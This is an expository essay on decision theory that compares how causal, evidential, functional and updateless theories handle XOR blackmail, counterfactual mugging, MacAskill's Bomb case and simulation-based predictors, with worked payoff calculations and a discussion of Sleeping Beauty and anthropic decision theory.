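The agent's output can affect the situation she faces, through s, and the payoffs in and out of the choice, through u and v. It cannot affect P(*f*), which does not contain *a*. In the termite case, switching from paying to refusing changes s from 0 to 1 if there are termites and from 1 to 0 if there are none. If there are termites, switching gains her nothing, because she loses $1,000,000 with or without a letter. If there are none, it saves her the $1,000 she would have paid. So she has a great deal of influence over when the letter comes, but the most she can gain from it is that $1,000.

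Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's complaint, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture their captive, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red to indicate tails or green to indicate heads, and it is right 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. The kidnappers then wipe his memory, and he knows that he does the same thing every time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the red light he sees may be a second-round flash after a green one, or one that he rigged himself, so his chance of torture is between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent therefore pays to make the signal less informative, although the coin has already landed.

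This argument relies on a disputed assumption about how John should reason when he does not know which round he is in. On one rival view, he learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, so paying does not improve his news. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on that view. XOR blackmail does not need the disputed assumption, so it is the safer example, even though its predictor is less realistic.

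### Omega's button

An agent might still feel that she ought to pay if the background fact were important enough. *The sin of updating when you can change whether you exist*, a LessWrong post, tests this with the survival of humanity. The agent wakes in the year 2100 after decades in suspension. Omega, the forum's stock name for an honest and very accurate predictor, hands her a button. If she presses it, Omega will slowly torture her and her friends to death; otherwise, they can live more or less normal lives. Omega explains that either humanity has come safely through an explosive growth of intelligence (FOOM) and Omega predicted that she would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out (DOOM) and Omega predicted that she would not. In any other case, Omega would have woken her without giving her the button.

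The rule is the same as for the termite letter. Unless its forecast is wrong, Omega offers the button only if exactly one of "humanity is extinct" and "she will press" is true. Let humanity's survival be worth *L*, a very large number, and the torture −1. Suppose FOOM and DOOM are equally likely and Omega forecasts correctly 99% of the time.

| | If FOOM | If DOOM | Value by her prior beliefs | Value after updating on the button |
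|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Gets the button 99% of the time, average payoff *L* − 0.99 | Gets it 1% of the time, average payoff −0.01 | *L*/2 − 0.5 | 0.99*L* − 1 |
| Don't press | Gets the button 1% of the time, payoff *L* | Gets it 99% of the time, payoff 0 | *L*/2 | 0.01*L* |

The post describes a "naive Bayesian" agent who uses the last column. For each policy, she works out how likely FOOM is given that she holds the button and follows that policy, and gets 99% if she presses and 1% if she doesn't. She presses, believing that she is giving up her life to save humanity.

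The updateless agent uses the preceding column. She compares the policies by *SUDT*, a toy version of UDT for problems in which an agent's own presence is evidence. Pressing leaves the chance of FOOM at one half and lowers her expected payoff by 0.5, because someone who would press gets the button half the time and Omega tortures her whenever she does. This difference doesn't depend on Omega's accuracy or on *L*. Someone who would not press also gets the button half the time, so her policy doesn't change how often she faces the choice, only whether she is likely to face it in a flourishing world or a dead one.

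A one-boxer can consistently refuse to press the button. She takes one box because doing so goes with a full one, and in Newcomb's problem the forecast determines what is in the box. Omega's forecast, by contrast, had no effect on what happened to humanity. Omega looked at what had happened, forecast her choice, and used both to decide whether to give her the button. If she had settled her policy before any of this happened, pressing would still have saved nobody, whereas one-boxing would have put money in the box.

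Perhaps the naive agent updates in the wrong way. In a variant from the post, she keeps her prior probabilities but gives a value of zero to every world where she does not get the button. Pressing is then worth half of 0.99*L* − 1 and not pressing is worth half of 0.01*L*, so she still presses. The variant would suit someone who did not care what happened in worlds where Omega never offered her the button, even to a version of herself who was the same until seconds before. Few people have such preferences. The variant also has a fault as a general method of updating, because adding the same constant to every payoff can change its advice. In ordinary decision theory, that makes no difference.

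### A coin that no policy can move

The homeowner and the sleeper can influence when they face a choice, but they gain nothing by it. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent has no influence over whether she faces the choice, yet her policy is worth thousands of dollars. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks her for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. She first hears of the game when Omega tells her the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

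Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega need not be perfect, since paying is the better policy as long as it predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time. After tails, however, paying seems absurd, because the agent gives up $100 and nobody will ever give her anything for it. Nesov closes off the easy ways round this. She had no chance to bind herself, Omega will never come back, and she is not to suppose that a copy of her in some parallel world is collecting the $10,000.

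LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, while a UDT agent pays because her decision can influence both the heads and tails branches. In the formula, the coin is a background fact that determines whether the choice arises, so s is 1 on tails and 0 on heads, whatever her output. Her output does change v on heads, from $0 to $10,000, because a predictor sets the payoff there based on what she would do on tails.

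The $4,950 also depends on which predictors the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only when *p* is below about 33%. After meeting Omega, the agent can ignore No-mega only if she updates on that meeting, and an agent who refuses to update on the coin needs a reason to update on who tossed it. Nesov calculates the value from just before the toss, with Omega's game already given. A strictly updateless agent would start earlier, and her answer would depend on how likely she then thought each kind of predictor was.

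A symmetric version makes the benefit of paying harder to dismiss as hypothetical. Omega asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one who always refuses gets nothing. But her response to heads determines only whether she gets the $10,000 on tails, and vice versa. An agent who has seen heads and can change her response to heads without changing her response to tails still saves $100 by refusing. The sure $9,900 gives her a reason to pay only if she regards the two responses as parts of one policy.

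For the hitchhiker, by contrast, the choice comes with the benefit, because she has to pay only if she has reached the city alive. The table compares the four cases, assuming the hitchhiker's driver is 99% accurate.

| Case | Effect of the output on the situation | Effect on the payoff | Background fact it leaves alone | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether she reaches the city | Her life, less the $1,000 fare | That she was stranded in the desert | Pay, by $979,010 |
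| XOR blackmail | Whether the letter comes with termites or without | The $1,000 demand | Whether the house has termites | Refuse, by $990 |
| Omega's button | Whether the button comes in FOOM or in DOOM | The torture | Whether humanity survived | Don't press, by 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | None | $100 on tails, $10,000 on heads | How the coin landed | Pay, by $4,950 |

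## Does the argument survive once the agent knows it is in the choice?

An agent who pays Omega after the coin lands tails gives up $100 she could have kept, because paying was the better policy by the beliefs she held before the toss. By the same reasoning, an agent who has received a blackmailer's letter should refuse, although refusing can no longer stop the letter from coming, and many critics find this absurd.

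In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain he will never face anything similar again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT tells him to refuse because blackmailers seldom write to people who refuse, but Schwarz can't see how that matters to someone who already has the letter, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

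Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers equally often. An FDT agent then refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times. At 99% accuracy, she pays, because a policy of paying costs 99 cents on average and one of refusing costs $10,000. Schwarz can stipulate a sufficiently accurate blackmailer, though, because he objects to the kind of reasoning FDT uses, whatever the numbers. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection. He finds refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

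### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the conflict starker in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times, and left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

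CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. To see why an FDT agent takes the bomb, let *D* be the cost of death in dollars, and treat the choice as what to do on seeing the bomb. If there is no bomb, she takes Left for free, so *v* is zero. The selection formula gives

EU(Left) = −10⁻²⁴ × *D*

EU(Right) = −(1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

Left is the better output whenever *D* is below about $10²⁶. An agent who values her life at a trillion dollars loses a trillionth of a dollar on average if her policy is to take Left, and almost $100 if it is to take Right. If she refused to put any finite price on burning to death, FDT would recommend Right. But a critic could replace death with the loss of a hand, since most people accept a tiny risk of losing a hand in exchange for other things they value.

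MacAskill thinks that no such calculation is relevant when the agent can see the bomb. His principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs* is that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need expected utility because she has no uncertainty. One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever she counts as part of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

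Guaranteed Payoffs rules out much more than taking the bomb. Under it, the hitchhiker should not pay once she is in the city, unless she cares about keeping her word. Suppose also that someone offers $2 on heads in return for $1 on tails, but only to people he expects to pay up. The bet is worth 50 cents on average. An agent who follows the principle refuses to pay when she loses, so someone who can foresee this won't bet with her. MacAskill accepts consequences of this sort. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay *because paying is the better policy* has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, and needs a different reason for taking Right in Bomb. The size of the loss can't be that reason, because the calculation already includes *D*.

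The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog adds another case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those who it predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. An FDT agent who values being awake more than her leg will cut it off, although Bentham's Bulldog points out that the chance that she is awake is already 100% by then.

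This is the hitchhiker's problem with a leg in place of the fare, except that nobody saved the agent in exchange for a promise, nobody gains from her loss, and thirty years have passed. A reader who would pay the driver but keep the leg is probably responding to these differences. If so, the widespread feeling that the hitchhiker should pay supports FDT less than it seems to, because FDT ignores all three differences.

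### What did the simulation see?

MacAskill does not specify what the predictor showed her simulation of the agent, and a commenter on his essay points out that this matters. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty left box. It would have taken Left, so the predictor would have kept the real box empty unless she made a mistake. An agent who sees a bomb can therefore infer that the predictor made her one-in-10²⁴ mistake. The predictor never considered how the agent would respond to a bomb, so the agent's response affects only whether she dies, and under UDT she should take Right.

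The conflict arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, along with the note. The predictor then arms the real box if the simulation pays to avoid the bomb. The commenter grants that this version of the objection has real force, at least against applying UDT to human beings. (It also invites the reply that an agent who sees a bomb may herself be the simulation, which is the subject of the next section.)

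### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares has a general answer to people who say that the letter or the bomb is already there. He says that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. A reader commenting on *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes his explanation that programmers write an algorithm to go through the possible actions, model the outcome of each and return the best one, so that returning a worse one would be a contradiction. According to Soares, all the power of decision-making comes from inducing contradictions like this.

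Suppose a perfect predictor cooks for a guest and serves only dishes it expects her to eat. She hates liver. If her algorithm returns "refuse" when she is served liver, the cook will never serve it to her, because it would predict her refusal. Now suppose she sees liver on her plate and reasons that she must be about to eat it, because the cook never serves anything a guest will refuse. If she reasons this way, she will eat liver when it is served, so the cook can serve it to her. She infers her output from what is on the plate, but the cook had to work out that output before deciding what to serve.

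This shows that seeing the liver gives her no reason to eat it, but not that she can make her situation inconsistent. If there is liver on the table, its being there is consistent with everything else that is true, including whatever she goes on to do. She can, however, have an algorithm that a perfect cook would never present with liver.

Soares's answer is weaker when the predictor is fallible. The reader who quoted him argued that FDT agents do worse only in situations that could not occur, but Schwarz replied that he had meant every predictor in his examples to be fallible. A refuser who has a letter is then unlucky, because refusing made her situation improbable but not impossible. Another defender suggested that a refuser who seems to have a letter is very likely a counterfactual version of herself. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him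 merely hypothetical.

### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski defends FDT's verdict on Bomb without claiming that the situation is impossible. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, he proposes that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. In Bomb, a predictor shows a simulated agent a bomb, then arms the real box if the simulated agent pays to take Right. Demski would judge a decision algorithm by how well it does over the whole construction. MacAskill starts the story when the bomb is already in view, but his description of the predictor implies that things could have gone otherwise. Taking Left is the best policy given the probabilities in that description.

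A *decision point* consists of an agent's beliefs and values at a moment, together with her available actions. A decision algorithm returns an action for any decision point. On Demski's view, most philosophers mistake a decision point for a decision problem. A decision problem is a process, possibly involving chance, into which a theorist inserts an algorithm. The process queries the algorithm at one or more decision points and returns a history of events and a payoff. It may query the algorithm at a decision point that never really occurs, as a predictor does, but it is not allowed to read the algorithm's code. The problem is *calibrated* for an algorithm if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when that algorithm is inserted.

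In the smoking lesion problem, most smokers have the lesion and most abstainers don't. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer distinguishes people with the lesion from people without it. A CDT agent who knows her own theory has to doubt either the statistics or their relevance to her. She can't face the problem with accurate beliefs, so it is unfair to criticise her for what she would do in it.

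If the predictor in Bomb were perfect, an agent who takes Left would have the same excuse, because she would never see a real bomb. But MacAskill's predictor can err, so once in 10²⁴ runs an agent who takes Left does face a bomb, and everything she believes about it is true. She still has to choose, and calibration is only a reason to count the other runs as well.

There are two ways to check whether her beliefs are accurate. *Observation calibration* compares them with the histories in which her observation is true, and Bomb passes this test. *Subjective-state calibration* compares them with every occasion on which the process queries her in that state, including queries inside a simulation. Bomb fails this test for an agent who takes Left, because almost every time she seems to see a bomb, she is in the predictor's simulation and no real bomb exists. To meet this stricter standard, the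 predictor would have to let the simulated agent know that she might be in a simulation. Demski prefers observation calibration because it allows more problems, and it also favours UDT.

MacAskill objects to judging choices by prior expected utility at all. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He argues that judging by his prior would require him to choose avocado. Demski replies that a policy assigns a choice to each state of information. The best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so an agent who has found that she prefers hummus chooses hummus. Demski's reply is correct, and it shows that the dispute is narrow. Updateless agents use what they learn much as other agents do, except where their response to learning it affects what happens in other cases.

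Demski's standard has drawbacks, however. UDT defines the best algorithm for each calibrated problem, but no single algorithm is best for all of them, because which one is best depends on a prior that is not specified in the problem given to the agent. CDT and EDT agents need only their current beliefs (including, for CDT, beliefs about causes). It is also unclear what a real person's prior is, or which mathematical truths it should include. A critic can also say that Demski has changed the question, because he asks which algorithm does best when a theorist inserts it into the problem, and someone looking at a bomb wants to know which box to take.

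### The price of a policy

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* emphasises that an agent who takes Left rarely meets a bomb. In all but one of 10²⁴ cases, the predictor foresees her choice, and she keeps both her life and her $100. If the boxes were closed, hardly anyone would object to these odds, which are far better than the odds of surviving a walk to the shops. But the boxes in Bomb are open, so the agent is no longer taking a risk, because she can already see the result.

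Defenders can reply that good policies often turn out badly in some cases. Suppose a ransomware gang can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the gang has wasted its work and drawn the attention of the police. The gang therefore attacks only companies it expects will pay, and almost never attacks one that would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times, it misjudges a company that would refuse, and that company suffers a huge loss to save $100. The company's directors might accept that risk because the same policy prevents almost all attacks. Similarly, people who reject insultingly small shares of a sum of money lose those shares but teach others to offer more.

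Treating Bomb as a game makes FDT's verdict look less strange, since it turns a bizarre act into one that people recognise from bargaining. It doesn't show that the verdict is right, because game theorists have long argued about whether a rational player would carry out a threat when doing so no longer benefits her. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, notes that game theory is full of rational agents who end up badly off because they cannot make credible threats or assurances. He is assuming that a rational player would not carry out such a threat unless something bound her to it.

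A reader of an essay by Bentham's Bulldog compared Bomb to a lottery in which a $100 ticket has one chance in a trillion trillion of winning $1 million. Buying a ticket is unwise even if, unknown to the buyer, it will win. The reader argued that one unlucky branch likewise doesn't make taking Left unwise. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a wrong recommendation refutes a theory, however rare the case, but an unlucky result does not. Others pointed out that the buyer does not know which ticket will win, whereas the agent can see the bomb. A buyer who knew that her ticket would win should buy it. The lottery therefore supports FDT only if the agent should ignore what she can see, and the two sides disagree about whether she should.

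### Right as a commitment

Perhaps FDT's defenders should stop claiming that taking Left is rational. One proposal is to recast their theories as a theory of commitment, which would keep the recommendations but drop that claim. Everyone agrees that an agent who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. She might as well make a general commitment to act as if she had already made every commitment it would have been good to make. She then pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left despite the bomb. Before seeing the boxes, she would have accepted one chance in 10²⁴ of dying to save $100. When she sees them, she recognises that taking Left does her no good, but takes it out of loyalty to her past self.

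This account explains how a sane person could take Left without believing she could change the past. It also comes close to what Schwarz already accepts, which is that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, though he thinks she could not rationally decide to. He grants that if an ideally rational agent knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction and can bind herself, she will bind herself to one-box, and will then one-box when the time comes. But in his view she does not *decide* to one-box, because she has made her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan.

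But an agent may not have made any commitment. Someone who has never thought about predictors and wakes up in front of the bomb has no promise to keep. Even if she would have made one had she considered the matter, that does not bind her in the way that actually making it might. If she should still take Left, the reason is that Left is the better policy, and the commitment adds nothing. She may also lack the power to bind herself. People do get up early because they resolved to the night before, but whether anyone could keep a resolution to burn to death is a question for psychology, as acknowledged in the proposal.

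A causal decision theorist also has less reason to make the commitment than this account suggests. As the case of the extortionist with the original source code showed, she has no causal reason to commit herself in order to influence a forecast that no longer depends on her. This hardly matters for most people, since nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail. But the commitment she has reason to make does not cover every case in which FDT tells her to act against her present interests.

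### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT deserves acceptance largely because agents who follow it get more utility. Schwarz replies that whether they do depends on how one measures success. Among agents who already have the blackmailer's letter, CDT agents lose $1 and FDT agents are ruined. Among agents who already see a million dollars in a transparent box, CDT agents leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents can do better only if the comparison also counts which problems each kind of agent ends up facing.

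Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count this, at least when an agent faces different problems because of her own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its lifetime would count it. But he thinks it is somewhat better to test which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he cannot prove that his test is better.

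The engineer might also prefer to change what the agent wants. If someone is proud enough to choose ruin over giving in to a blackmailer, refusing is the rational choice under CDT, and blackmailers who understand him will leave him alone. He gets the benefit claimed for FDT without evaluating outputs. This works because he minds ruin less than humiliation, so it doesn't help someone who wants above all to avoid ruin.

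The environment matters too. An obvious example is a world in which someone tortures everyone who follows FDT. One of Schwarz's commenters replied that no decision theory could protect its followers from a person who punishes them for following it, so the example is not evidence against any particular theory. Schwarz later gave a subtler example, *Newcomb's Revenge*. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it judged that the agent would *two-box in the original Newcomb's problem*. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because their choice there does not affect what the demon puts in the box. If the demon and the original predictor are both 99% accurate, the average winnings are as follows.

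| What the agent does in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

If an agent will face one of these two problems, being a one-boxer is better only if the chance of Newcomb's Revenge is below about 49.97%. Schwarz considers the two problems equally far-fetched, so he sees no general reason to expect one-boxers to do better. A commenter replied that people often decide whom to trust by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that the resemblance may depend on treating people as if they cared only about money or pleasure, when most also care about integrity and other people.

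Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. They claim that FDT does best in problems where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand, and here it depends on what she would do in a different one. This difference is real but hard to state precisely. An agent who refuses blackmail gains from her policy when no letter comes, so she benefits from what she would do in a choice she isn't facing. "The dilemma at hand" therefore has to include the blackmailer's decision whether to write. But if it can include that, someone who expects to meet either Newcomb's predictor or the vengeful demon can reasonably treat both as parts of one larger problem. A UDT agent would do this, and would one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem depending on which of them she thought more likely. So Newcomb's Revenge undermines the claim that one-boxers do better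 in general, but not Demski's more modest claim that UDT does best by the agent's own prior.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that if the test is average success, EDT agents beat FDT agents in the smoking lesion problem, since they smoke less and so have better health. This would be true only if the lesion affected which theory people followed. Otherwise, lesions are equally common in both groups, so EDT agents get cancer as often as FDT agents and also miss the pleasure of smoking. His better argument is that each theory can claim to win by its own standard. A theory's success by its own standard won't persuade someone who doesn't already accept that standard.

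### Acts and dispositions

MacAskill thinks much of this dispute comes from evaluating different things. A theory can be about which acts are right or about which method an agent should use to choose her acts, and the two can have different answers. In chess, a player wins by giving checkmate, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as the method that would bring an agent the most utility over her life. He takes CDT and EDT to be theories of which acts are right, in which case FDT does not conflict with either.

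MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best method. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that it would depend on the world she lived in. If the predictors were long dead, and he knew what was in her boxes but she did not, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both. No one could apply any of these theories all day, because the calculations would be impossible, so the best method for a real person would be a set of rough rules.

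MacAskill himself suggests judging acts, characters, rules and everything else by their causal effects, a view he calls *global* CDT. On this view, a person who will often meet people able to judge her character should become someone who cooperates and keeps her promises, but defecting may still be the right act on a particular occasion. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that an irrational act can come from a disposition worth having.

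Under global CDT, it can be right for an agent to become a person who refuses blackmail, provided that she does so before the blackmailer makes his prediction. But in Schwarz's case, her disposition has only bad effects after the letter arrives, because the blackmailer has already written, no one else will ever try to blackmail her, and remaining a refuser will ruin her. If she could change her character at that moment, then under global CDT she should change it and pay the $1. Someone who had never thought about blackmail until she opened the letter should also pay. UDT prescribes refusal for both of them, as it would have before the letter came.

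## Could the agent be the predictor's copy of itself?

An agent who holds a blackmailer's letter usually assumes that she is the person he wrote to. If he predicted her response by running a detailed simulation of her, she could be wrong, because the simulated agent also sees a letter, remembers the same life and wonders what to do. The simulation's choice causally affects what the original goes on to face. An agent who might be the simulation can therefore sometimes reach FDT's verdicts by following CDT, without setting aside anything she has observed.

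### The hitchhiker in a simulated city

Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker makes her forecast by running one perfect simulation of the hitchhiker arriving in the city. If the simulated hitchhiker pays, the driver takes the real one to the city; otherwise, she leaves the real one in the desert. A hitchhiker in the city can't tell whether she is real or simulated, so she gives each possibility a degree of belief, or *credence*, of 1/2. In either case, she cares about what happens to the real hitchhiker.

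If she is the simulation, paying gets the original rescued, which is worth $1,000,000, or $999,000 after the original pays her own fare. If she is the original, paying loses her $1,000. Paying therefore has an expected gain of about $500,000 and an expected cost of $500, so a CDT agent pays. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out that this requires no influence on the past, because an agent who is the simulation acts before the predictor decides.

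If the hitchhiker expects the original to pay, she does better by paying whenever her credence in being the simulation is above one in a thousand, so it needn't be 1/2. But the right credence depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to refuse, she should conclude that she is the simulation, since the driver would have left the original in the desert. Paying would then gain the original $1,000,000, so she has a reason to change her mind. If she expects to pay, both the simulation and the original reach the city, so a credence of 1/2 is reasonable and she has no reason to change her mind. In a comment on Carlsmith (2021), *Can you control the past?*, Nesov makes the general point that an agent's policy determines which of its instances exist as well as how they act.

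In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) do the same calculation for Newcomb's problem. If the agent has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, one-boxing has an expected payoff $499,500 higher than two-boxing. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed it in 2005.

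### An instance that cannot tell itself apart

This reasoning requires the predictor to create a copy of the agent that cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original. Carlsmith imagines that the simulated agent in Newcomb's problem reads on the wall that she is the simulation. She can then one-box, which makes the predictor fill box B, while the original reads that she is real and takes both boxes. The predictor's forecast is then wrong, so a predictor who relies on simulation has to keep the simulated agent from finding out that she is simulated.

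However, a predictor might not need a simulation. If the driver judges the hitchhiker by her face, there is no simulated hitchhiker, so anyone who has reached the city is the original, and a CDT agent there keeps her $1,000. In *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research foundation FQXi, Patrick Hayden raises the possibility that certain quantum computations could let a predictor learn the result of a simulation without bringing a copy of the agent's consciousness into existence.

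Bentham's Bulldog objects that he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. Suppose the hitchhiker reasons this way, concludes that she is the original and keeps her money. An accurate simulation of her goes through the same steps and also refuses to pay, so the driver leaves the original in the desert. If the simulation did not go through those steps, it would differ from her in a way that affects her choice, and the driver could not rely on it.

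This reply shows that the hitchhiker can't outwit an accurate driver by believing she is conscious, but not that her belief is unjustified. Some philosophers think a conscious person has direct knowledge of her experience, which an unconscious duplicate lacks even if it reasons in the same words. On that view, the original hitchhiker can know she isn't the simulation, and a CDT agent who knows this should refuse to pay. The objection then defeats the simulation argument, although an accurate driver will still leave agents who act on it to die in the desert.

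In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares gives a different reply. He grants that the whole person does not exist inside the prediction, but says her decision algorithm for a simple problem may well run there, and he thinks the algorithm is what exerts the control. An FDT agent can accept this reply because she does not need to wonder whether she is inside the prediction. It does not help a CDT agent, who needs to think that she herself might be the one acting there.

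### A copy that cares about the original

The hitchhiker's calculation also assumes that the simulation wants the original to live. Bentham's Bulldog objects that decision theorists usually assume agents are self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would not care about someone outside. Carlsmith works out what follows for Newcomb's problem, supposing that the predictor will shut down the simulation as soon as it has chosen, so the simulation gets nothing either way. An agent who is 99% confident that both versions of herself will two-box then calculates as follows.

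| | If she is the simulation | If she is the original | Expected payoff at credence 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | $11,000 | $5,500 |

The agent takes both boxes. Carlsmith notes that she would do so whatever her initial credences, provided she thinks she might be the original. Similarly, a selfish hitchhiker sees that paying has an expected cost of $500 and no benefit.

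One reply is that the simulation ought to care about the stranded person. It remembers being stranded in the desert and thinks of that person's future as its own, so it would be odd for it to lose interest on learning that it is running on a computer. Carlsmith answers that caring only about oneself is consistent. To object to it is to object to what the agent wants, and decision theory is supposed to work for agents with all sorts of wants. A defender can add that a selfish person who expects someone to copy her would, before the copying, want every later instance to look after the original. That is true, but it gives her a reason to bind herself beforehand, which CDT has always allowed, and doesn't give a selfish copy a reason to pay afterwards.

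Carlsmith accepts that a CDT agent can one-box when the predictor uses a simulation, if she cares about the original. He denies that this rescues CDT, because he thinks the strongest case against it is the prisoner's dilemma between perfect copies who each want money only for themselves. Even if a player is unsure which copy she is, she will earn more by defecting, according to CDT. Carlsmith also considers versions in which she knows which one she is, because she wears a blue hat and her twin wears a red one, or because someone altered the twin's values during the copying. If their choices are still closely correlated, he thinks she should cooperate, and doubt about her identity can't be the reason.

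He adds that such doubt isn't what persuades him to one-box. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem repeatedly with play money, trying every trick he can think of, and finding box B full whenever he takes only that box. By the time he faced the real boxes, he would feel that he was choosing between a million dollars and a thousand, without having asked how the predictor works. This explains only what persuades him, and causal theorists would say that the game had taught him only what the predictor rewards.

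### Sleeping Beauty and linked decisions

If there is one perfect simulation and one original, it seems natural for the agent to give equal credence to being either. The right credences are harder to determine when the predictor is imperfect. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills box B at random. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, and she cannot tell from anything she sees which choice she is making.

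This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her only on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of awakenings follow heads.

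With the 75% predictor, a halfer has credence 1/4 that she is the simulation, and a thirder has credence 1/3. Either credence is enough to make a CDT agent one-box, but the two can lead to different choices if the predictor simulates less often. A thirder who follows CDT one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold above which one-boxing is the better policy. For a halfer, the threshold is about 50.10%, so if the accuracy is between these two figures, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes even though she would have done better by committing to one.

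Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the dispute by asking what Beauty should do instead of what she should believe. Suppose that at each awakening someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total winnings of all her awakenings, a policy of buying at price *x* is worth

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

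so she should buy below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average winnings per awakening, the policy is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or ½ − *x*, and she should buy only below £1/2, as a halfer would. Her price therefore depends on how she values her other awakenings, and it doesn't reveal a credence about the coin. Armstrong finds the same split among selfish agents, which is easiest to see in a variant where the experimenters create one copy of Beauty on heads and two on tails. A selfish copy doesn't care about the other copy after tails. If she also doesn't care about the single copy after heads unless it is physically her, she pays up to £2/3. If she counts whichever copy exists after heads as herself, she pays up to £1/2.

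Armstrong then replaces credences about being a given copy with *linkings*. A linking restricts which combinations of choices two agents could make, and it is *self-confirming* if believing it leads the agents to make it true. For example, two identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they instead believe they will choose differently, they still reason the same way and choose alike, so that linking is not self-confirming. An agent who follows *anthropic decision theory* (ADT) accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximizes expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

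The method does not require identical agents. Suppose each of Beauty's awakenings has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. They can still accept that they will choose alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. Between those prices, if they believed they would choose alike, only an awakening that liked the colour would have a reason to buy, so the belief could turn out false.

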